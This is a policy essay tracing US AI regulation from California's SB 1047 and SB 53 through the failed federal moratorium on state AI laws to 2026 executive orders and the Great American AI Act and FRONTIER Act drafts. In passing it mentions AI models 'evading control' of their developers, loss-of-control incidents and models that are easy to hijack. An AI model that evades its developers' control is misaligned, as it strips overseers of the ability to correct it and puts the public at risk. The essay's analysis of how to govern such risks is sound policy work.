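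Newsom also faced pressure to sign SB 1047. Its supporters included Hinton, Bengio, several large unions and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, according to a press release quoted in *SB 1047 Was Vetoed, But Public Commentary Now Can Assist*. Still, the veto is easy to explain without the institutes' influence. Newsom began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many of those companies, their investors and prominent members of his own party wanted a veto. R Street's coalition letter even borrowed one of its main arguments from the members of Congress. The institutes probably helped opponents refine their case, but they did not persuade Newsom that the danger was imaginary.

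### SB 53

Newsom's expert group, led by Li, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, published its report in 2025. Wiener carried a new bill, SB 53, that followed the report's emphasis on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

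The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called SB 53 a lighter approach. The table compares the two bills. Its catastrophe threshold comes from Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, and its penalty comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
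| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Publish one and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish one |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general | To the Office of Emergency Services |
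| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. Shortly before passing the bill, legislators lowered its maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the 2024 coalition letter, opposed it.

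Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it regulated models by size, then signed a law that used the same computing threshold. The two decisions are not contradictory, since a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, but they suggest that the duties and liability mattered more to him than the threshold. The new law still has the problem he identified. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. From 2027, a state department must report every year on whether to change the threshold.

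The institutes' response focused on who should make the rules. Eleven days before the signing of SB 53, Thierer urged a House subcommittee to create a national framework (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, he and Kevin Frazier, a law professor, accused California and three other states of trying to impose their will on the country. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* repeated the older argument, tracing many state rules to a European model "based on fear of the unseen". That description fits SB 53 poorly, because the law mainly requires large developers to explain precautions that they choose themselves.

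The complaint about jurisdiction is stronger. SB 53's main duties apply to about five to eight companies, according to Brookings, and all of them sell far beyond California. Bullock, who favors frontier regulation, agrees that the federal government has much more capacity to do it well. He also notes that Musk's xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

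SB 53 made catastrophic risk from AI a subject of state law. Its definition of that risk covers misuse and also models that evade the control of their developer or user. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had adopted substantially identical transparency rules, and a draft federal bill copied some of California's provisions almost word for word.

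## The proposed moratorium on state AI laws, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024, while California legislators were still amending SB 1047, Thierer proposed that Congress temporarily block such laws. Borrowing the word "pause" from the previous year's open letter, he wrote in an article for the R Street Institute that some critics wanted to pause AI development, but "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals." A year later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

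### A pause on regulation

Thierer called his plan a "learning period" moratorium, and it would have bound federal agencies as well as the states. Congress would bar any new general-purpose AI regulator, any licensing scheme, "open-ended algorithmic liability" and state or local rules that interfered with a national market. The moratorium would give small companies and open-source developers time to grow, and policymakers time to work out which problems needed rules. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply, and states would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement.

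He added that policymakers could "fill gaps as necessary", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on new rules. If a legislature found a harm that existing law did not cover, the moratorium would either stop the legislature from acting or accomplish very little. ITIF's innovation principle avoids this conflict because it lets a government act once a specific problem has arisen.

Thierer took the idea to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June, six days after the article appeared (Thierer, 2024). The journalist Gideon Lichfield later credited him with suggesting it first, in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025).

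### Internet taxes and space tourists

Thierer's main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. Congress first passed it for three years, renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The comparison is partly valid. An online shop in 1998 could sell in every state and might have owed tax under many local rules, much as a chatbot company now has to track fifty legislatures. The ban on discriminatory taxes also resembles Thierer's preference for technology-neutral law. It prevented states from taxing a sale more heavily because it took place online, and his plan would prevent them from writing special rules for a decision because software had made it.

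But a state that postpones a tax can raise the money some other way, while postponing a rule on how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers may allow permanent harm. The 1998 law also left states free to regulate the internet in every way except taxation. California, for example, passed the country's first law on reporting data breaches in 2002, while the tax moratorium was in force. The growth of the internet in those years is therefore poor evidence that a new technology needs protection from state regulation.

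The history of the tax law also gives reason to doubt that a moratorium would be temporary. Congress set up a commission to study internet taxation, which reported in 2000, but then extended the ban several times and eventually made it permanent.

His second model, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, is a closer parallel because it concerns physical danger. It mostly prevents the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people who pay to fly into space, and after several extensions the restriction now runs until 2028. The agency can still protect people on the ground and restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury. Companies must also warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm has not consented to anything comparable.

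### From R Street's filing to the House bill

In early 2025 a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for advice on privacy law, including the effect of state AI rules on American leadership. Thierer (2025) replied for R Street on 3 April with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He preferred that Congress permanently override state AI rules that burden interstate commerce, but he doubted that members could agree on the details, so he offered the moratorium as a "way out of this predicament".

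On 14 May the full committee approved a moratorium by 29 votes to 24, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of President Trump's tax and spending program. The table compares R Street's filing with the clause that reached the Senate, as it appears in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

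| Subject | R Street filing | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Governments affected | Federal, state and local | State and local only |
| Laws affected | "certain new AI-related regulations" | Any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, whether new or old |
| Technology | Frontier models "at a minimum", plus AI discrimination laws | All AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems |
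| Length | "a certain period of time" | Ten years |
| General laws | Still apply to AI | Apply if they treat comparable non-AI systems the same way, but the drafting is unclear |
| Laws that help AI companies | Not discussed | Exempt |
| Criminal penalties | Not discussed | Exempt |
| Federal policy | A national framework | $500 million for AI and other modern systems at the Commerce Department |

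The committee kept the idea of a temporary halt to state regulation but dropped the federal half of the moratorium and any reference to learning. The House clause did not order a study or require anyone to report on which state laws had worked. Its ten-year term was also very long for this field, about the time between ITIF's superintelligence panel in 2015 and the Senate vote.

Lichfield saw a case for a narrow moratorium but thought the House version was much broader than Thierer's original proposal, which he read as mainly covering rules for AI developers. He compared a law on how companies build AI to telling Ford what cars to make, and a law on how people use it to a speed limit. The House clause would have blocked both kinds of law. Lichfield slightly understated the scope of Thierer's proposal, since Thierer also wanted to stop laws like Colorado's, which imposes duties on businesses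 that use AI to make important decisions about people.

The exceptions caused a further problem. A state could still enforce a law if its primary purpose was to make AI easier to deploy, it imposed no special requirements on AI, and it charged no unreasonable fees. Because "and" joined the conditions, a literal reading required a law to meet all three. An ordinary consumer-protection law would then fail the first, because its primary purpose is not to help companies deploy AI.

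*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, R Street's guide to the proposal, listed the conditions as if any one of them were enough (Frazier and Thierer 2025). A court might have agreed, since the clause refers to "generally applicable" laws and would make little sense if it excluded most of them. Frazier and Thierer also noted that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace state law. Still, supporters' promise that general laws would survive depended on judges reading a badly drafted sentence generously.

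Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. For example, rather than pass a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, which it defined to include any statistical model that produces a score to influence a human decision, so their suggested law would probably have been unenforceable too.

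Before the final vote, House Republicans exempted criminal penalties from the moratorium and limited it to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which excludes very little commercial AI. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*).

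The evidence that Thierer influenced the moratorium is stronger than the evidence that the institutes influenced Newsom's veto. He proposed a temporary moratorium a year before the committee did, defended it before Congress and sent it to the same committee in a filing six weeks before the vote. Many companies wanted preemption, but a time-limited halt was a more distinctive idea. The filing also shows that the committee influenced Thierer, since it quoted the chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had already warned against regulating "like Europe or California". Guthrie already believed that state laws were a problem, though he may have found Thierer's solution convenient.

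### Patchwork, squeeze and race

Thierer testified before one of the committee's subcommittees on 21 May, a week after the committee approved the moratorium. He said American innovators were caught between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. Companies often follow EU rules everywhere because making a separate product for Europe costs too much, and the "Sacramento Effect" applies the same idea to California.

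A moratorium could have blocked California's AI laws, but American companies would still have had to follow the EU's AI Act when they sold to Europeans.

The Sacramento Effect also conflicts with his other main image, a "patchwork" of state laws. Companies that follow California's rules everywhere have one demanding standard to meet, while companies facing a patchwork have many different ones. Both can happen, for different kinds of law, but they raise separate complaints. A patchwork is expensive, whereas the Sacramento Effect mainly raises the question of who should govern, since people in Texas have no vote in California.

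As evidence of a patchwork, Thierer cited state bills' inconsistent use of terms such as "high-risk", "deployer" and even "artificial intelligence". Inconsistent terms would add to a company's legal costs, but they do not show that obeying one state's law means breaking another's. He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room who faces hundreds of definitions and liability threats. Paperwork is harder for small companies, as the EU's own cost study found, but the argument does not fit frontier-model laws such as SB 53, which mainly bind a few large companies.

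Some Democrats agreed with him on this point. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed his state's AI law while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and later endorsed a federal moratorium. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". Their agreement is useful evidence because most of their party took the opposite position.

The third image was a race with China, in which state rules slow American companies, China catches up, and the United States loses economic and military power. The claim that state rules slow American companies needs evidence about particular laws. Rules on training or releasing frontier models might slow the leading laboratories if they are strict enough. But in 2025 Oregon barred nonhuman entities from using certain nursing titles, which seems unlikely to help China. Competition with China is a reason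 to examine frontier-model laws closely, but it does not justify suspending all other state AI laws.

### How many laws?

The number of bills was the most commonly cited evidence of a patchwork. Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state proposals in May 2024, more than 900 bills by the end of March 2025 and more than 1,000 by May. In an article at the end of June, he wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation" (R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*). Almost all of these were bills rather than enacted laws, and most bills fail.

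MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,136 AI-related state bills in 2025, of which 136 (12 percent) became law. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 65 of the new laws dealt with deepfakes, 19 imposed duties only on public bodies and 26 imposed no duties. Some of those 26 helped the industry, for example by allowing tests of self-driving vehicles.

Another 26 laws placed specific duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI. Most were narrow. Several prevented health insurers or their reviewers from letting an algorithm decide alone to refuse treatment, and others made companion chatbots disclose that they were not human. Only four imposed broad duties on developers:

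- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.
- A Texas law prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.
- A second California law stops defendants from blaming a harm on an AI system's autonomy.
- A third, from 2027, bars platforms from knowingly hosting generative systems that do not put hidden labels on their output.

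Only one of the four, SB 53, was mainly about catastrophic risk. No state passed a new law like Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest, and Colorado postponed its own law until June 2026. Without instruction from Congress, states had therefore rejected many of the laws that most worried Thierer.

Other counts are similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private-sector AI, of which 20 had passed. In a supplement, the group classified only about a tenth of 1,033 AI-related bills as private-sector use, fewer than it classified as health care (Future of Privacy Forum, *The State of State AI 2025*, 2025).

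Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He estimated that about 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers, which leaves roughly 60 of every 1,000. Since about 80 percent of state bills fail, perhaps 12 would become law. Adler's estimate was close, as MultiState's list of enacted laws has ten in its two categories for developers. He thought no more than about 40 bills a year mattered for frontier development, and he asked critics to point out actual contradictions between them.

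Ball, who had written with Thierer that April about the dangers of state AI laws, also thought the total number of bills needed explaining. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he called the total accurate but thought the vast majority of the bills deserved little attention. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), which opposed preemption, cited his view that only a few dozen were substantive regulation.

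Even if the number of laws is small, one strict law in a large state could affect the whole industry, as SB 1047 might have. But that is an argument about a few particular laws, and the figure of 1,000 bills does not support it.

### The case against a moratorium

Many opponents argued that states have a right to protect their residents. Hung (2026) asked what happens when a federal statute "threatens to erase the space for any local voice" for ten years. Tennessee was the first state to protect musicians against AI copies of their voices, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* observed that such a law might never have been possible under a federal freeze. In early June, 260 Republican, 259 Democratic and one independent state legislators signed a letter opposing the moratorium, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium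 on state AI laws* (2025).

Lichfield used Thierer's phrase "learning period" to argue against the moratorium. He said legislators who wanted such a period would learn most by letting all fifty states experiment at once. A ban on state rules would have removed one of the main sources of information about which rules work.

Thierer replied that states are not separate laboratories when one of them sets the standard for everyone. His argument holds for laws on building frontier models, because a company cannot easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, but not for most of the laws that states had passed. Nevada, for example, can restrict AI counseling in its schools without affecting schools in other states.

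Child safety carried more emotional weight. Megan Garcia of Florida had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that a moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". She overstated the effect, since lawsuits like hers could probably have continued under general law. But the moratorium also threatened state rules meant to prevent such deaths, including requirements that companion chatbots have a plan for users who talk about suicide.

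Opponents also objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress had preempted state telecommunications rules and internet taxes in the 1990s without creating new ones, and had relied on existing law to address any harm. The telecommunications example is weak because the Federal Communications Commission already oversaw that industry, while no agency had comparable authority over AI.

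An article from AEI argued that a moratorium would help produce a federal law because, as long as states were acting, members of Congress could say that the system worked and avoid difficult decisions. That is possible, but companies that prefer no regulation would have had less reason to negotiate once the states could not act. The history of privacy law is not encouraging either. States have passed privacy laws for years while Congress has failed to pass one, and the Carnegie Endowment blamed disagreements over preemption for the recent failures.

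Little of this opposition concerned extinction or catastrophe. AI safety advocates joined it, but the governors, parents and musicians who gave it political force were worried about children, fraud and states' rights. The Senate vote is therefore poor evidence that senators had come to fear advanced AI.

### The Senate vote

The budget bill gave supporters of the moratorium an unusual opportunity because it used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget measure by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most controversial bills need. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one, and a ban on state AI laws looked like an obvious candidate for exclusion.

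Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to solve this by making the ban a condition of receiving funds from a federal broadband program. Under the text he released on 5 June, states that took the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to a committee document. Thierer told MLex, a regulatory news service, that this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule" and that reconciliation was the realistic route, if not the preferable one (*US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*).

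Using budget reconciliation made the moratorium harder to defend. The Byrd rule, which threatened the moratorium, would also have excluded most federal safety standards, so Cruz could not easily offer senators a national law to replace the state ones. He also had to ask rural states to choose between their AI laws and federal broadband funding.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican critic of Cruz's proposal. On 30 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the period to five years. It also exempted laws on child safety, deceptive practices and people's rights in their own voice and likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The privacy group EPIC objected that many laws protecting people from AI necessarily burden it (EPIC (2025)). Thierer called the compromise reasonable but predicted the opposite problem, that states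 would disguise AI rules as general laws. Which of them was right would have depended on how the courts interpreted "undue".

Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on privacy and deepfakes: "But you know who has passed it? It is our states" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator to vote against it (Senate Press Gallery log, 2025). Trump signed the budget law three days later.

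Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and Tillis opposed the whole budget bill. Hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz claimed that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to the agreement. Once it was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four Republican votes were enough to defeat the moratorium if all the Democrats voted to remove it.

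The idea reached the Senate because Thierer had a proposal ready, the chairmen of both commerce committees wanted to limit state laws, and their party controlled Congress and had a large bill it was determined to pass. AI companies wanted relief too. Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency two years earlier, told Cruz in May that it would be very hard to comply with "50 different sets of regulation".

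The moratorium failed mainly because it divided Republicans. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in opposing it. They objected to Washington suspending laws that their own legislatures had passed. Arguments about California and Europe could not answer that objection, because the ban applied equally to Arkansas, Tennessee and Utah. A five-year moratorium on frontier-model laws alone might have done better, because it would have affected very few Republican states and no child-safety laws.

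### A narrower plan and the December order

Thierer (2025) returned to Congress on 18 September with a more detailed proposal, telling a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could try another moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law. He wanted to block state rules on frontier models and state requirements for companies to audit their systems for bias in advance. His proposal would still let states punish harmful uses under general law and set policy on AI in schools, policing and elections.

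He now recommended a federal replacement in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would "oversee frontier model safety and security issues". He said Congress could give the center more authority and money, and suggested that lawmakers also consider "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". His earlier plan had opposed any new general-purpose AI regulator. The defeat in July did not cause the whole change, because he had already told MLex in June that he wanted Congress to give the center a basis in law.

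One of his reasons was that states lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that may be relevant to AI safety. That is a good argument for federal regulation of frontier models, and many safety advocates accept it. It also implies that the safety of these models is a proper concern of government. In 2024 he had described such proposals as products of "far-fetched hypotheticals and dystopian sci-fi plots".

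Cruz included the moratorium in a legislative framework he published in September, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed it. In November, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Members of both parties objected again, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. The Byrd rule would not have kept federal AI standards out of the defense bill, but the leaders had no agreed standards to include, and the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

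On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money, much as in Cruz's version of the moratorium. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not affect state protections for children or states' own use of AI.

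The task force resembles a suggestion from the institutes. In a March 2025 filing, Chilson and Smith of the Abundance Institute had discussed a federal role in challenging state laws that restrict trade. Thierer cited the filing in September, when he suggested that the Justice Department might investigate state AI laws that could violate the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that bars states from unduly burdening trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law. The resemblance goes beyond a shared dislike of a patchwork of state laws, but the idea may have come from elsewhere, since investors at Andreessen Horowitz had promoted similar arguments and government lawyers would have known the doctrine.

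An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade judges to strike down state laws. The Supreme Court had made that harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. States also continued to legislate. Later in December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier AI law. In September, Thierer had quoted her as saying that different rules in different states were not "a model for inspiring innovation".

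## Federal frontier AI bills in 2026

Trump's December order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and by June 2026 the department had won one victory. Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one. But Jung (2026), a lawyer at TechFreedom, noted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission had missed their deadlines under the order, and that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time. Jung concluded that broad preemption had to come from Congress.

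### The January letter and the White House framework

Other supporters of preemption had already gone back to Congress on 28 January, when more than 40 organizations asked it to block certain state AI laws for a limited period. Americans for Prosperity published their letter as *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Thierer signed for R Street and Chilson for the Abundance Institute, alongside trade associations such as NetChoice. ITIF, TechFreedom and the Foundation for American Innovation did not sign.

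The signatories wrote that their proposal was "not about leaving AI unregulated", since existing laws would apply while Congress worked on a national framework. They did not suggest how long the block should last or what the framework should contain. They said that fragmented state rules threatened national security by causing American companies to fall behind, but did not discuss any danger from AI systems themselves.

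On 20 March the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legislative recommendations that Trump had requested in December. Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws, protect children and consumers, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalize developers when others used their models to break the law.

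The White House framework would have ended state laws such as California's SB 53. It called for national-security agencies to have the skills to understand frontier models and to plan for any concerns, in consultation with developers. It proposed no safety reports or tests, and it advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". If AI development is a matter of national security, that is a good reason to replace state rules with federal ones, but the framework contained hardly any federal rules for frontier developers.

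Thierer welcomed the White House proposal the same day. In the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, he approvingly quoted its advice against a new rulemaking body. He also accepted that many state laws would survive, and expected preemption to apply mainly to large frontier laboratories and their models. He had reached this narrower view of preemption by September 2025, when he also suggested that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) more authority over frontier safety. He did not repeat that suggestion in March 2026.

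The framework advises against creating a new regulator, and Thierer's 2024 moratorium plan would have barred one. His plan came early enough to have influenced the framework, but many Republicans already opposed new agencies, so the similarity is weak evidence that it did.

### Blackburn's rival draft

Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a much stricter plan for a national law. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would put a "duty of care" on AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026).

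Thierer called the 291-page draft a European-style "regulate-first" bill, objected to its open-ended liability, and wrote that it "flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". The draft would have required the Energy Department only to study nationalization, though a company might reasonably find even the study alarming.

A paragraph of Thierer's criticism reappeared that day in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (McGarry, 2026), an article from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, another signatory of the January letter. McGarry warned Congress against a "fearful and timid" view of technology that was "myopically obsessed with safety". This repeats the technopanic argument, and McGarry offered no evidence about what frontier models could do.

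ITIF's Center for Data Innovation rejected the draft too. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, Omaar (2026) called it "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech."

The most detailed criticism came from the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, published on 9 April 2026. Blackburn wanted the Energy Department to set up a program for evaluating advanced AI within 90 days, with no extra money. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, or they could not release the model. The article argued that such work belonged at CAISI and that collecting the weights would create another target for spies, noting that hackers had broken into the Energy Department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014.

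That is a good argument against storing the weights at the Energy Department. The article also called CAISI's voluntary testing "a healthy equilibrium". It treated the dispute over mandatory tests as settled because the administration had already decided that CAISI would work by agreement with companies. But within weeks, White House officials were discussing mandatory approval for new models.

### Mythos and the White House

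The discussions followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Because the model could find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic began with a limited release, called Project Glasswing, to give companies and the government time to prepare. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, previewed an executive order that might require companies to get government approval before releasing advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the idea in MacKenzie's *ARI applauds White House Move to Oversee AI*.

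Technology companies and other White House officials resisted, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

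The order also set up a voluntary review of new models before release. The National Security Agency and other agencies would develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Companies could then submit such models for review during a 30-day window. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* called the lack of a requirement the order's main flaw.

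CSIS concluded that worries about Mythos had barely changed the administration's approach. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) instead described "a small but meaningful shift", because the White House now accepted that government could help make AI secure. CSIS was right that companies had almost no new duties, but the government had begun defining when a model's abilities were dangerous enough to examine before release. In 2024 R Street's coalition had opposed SB 1047 partly because it considered the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". The White House was now preparing for one of those harms, a major cyberattack.

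Chilson raised a practical problem with reviews by pointing out that companies had recently released six models in three months. Lawfare cited him when it asked whether CAISI could keep up with a 90-day review. The answer depends on staff and money, and the same problem would apply to a voluntary program as well as a mandatory one. The Lawfare article still considered the cyber threat serious enough to justify the costs of reviewing models.

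On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much harsher step of using export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with similar abilities to Mythos. Bullock wrote that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He called this "a de facto licensing regime" that relied on laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

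Opponents of frontier AI laws had generally compared them with a free market, but with the Fable order the government showed that it could shut down public access to a model without such a law. A company might prefer a statute that limited this power, even if it also required audits.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been negotiating a bill for months. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and wanted to override state laws. Trahan wanted stronger oversight of AI companies, and wrote that she had decided to support a joint bill because of Mythos. They released their draft on 4 June. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), invited comments before the bill's formal introduction.

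The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as SB 53. Companies with such a model and more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new one. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control, to CAISI within 15 days. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

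Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have heavier duties. They would publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk, then hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private reviewer licensed by CAISI. The IVO would check twice a year whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

To pass under the draft, a company would have to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This is a cost-benefit test, much like comparing a benefit of 10 with a possible harm of 1,000, so the draft did not follow the strong precautionary principle that ITIF and Thierer had opposed. The test has the same weakness as that comparison, because verifiers would have to guess the probability of events that have never happened.

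The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm could come from a model helping with a weapon, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control" by its developer or user. A Republican who had recently supported a ten-year halt to state regulation had therefore agreed to include loss of control in a federal bill.

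In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The main duties on developers would also expire after three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would displace frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

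Bullock expected courts to go further. He noted that the Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how chatbots talk to children might count as a rule on development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. He called the federal safety provisions the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption of state law was narrowed.

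Bullock also answered people who thought state laws made the bill unnecessary. Illinois requires audits, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules on auditors' independence and revoke their licenses. Bullock doubted that the department's leaders cared much about AI safety, but thought the legal powers were worth creating before an emergency.

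Under the draft, CAISI could fine a company for failing to hire a verifier or for denying the verifier access to records, but Bullock could not find a clear penalty for ignoring the verifier's advice.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption clause. Leaders of two unions called the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry", and NetChoice, which represents technology companies, feared that audits would expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

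### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It dropped the earlier draft's long sections on jobs, education and research. The table draws on summaries by Trahan's office of the June draft and the July bill.

| Subject | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
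| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Very large developer | No such category | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
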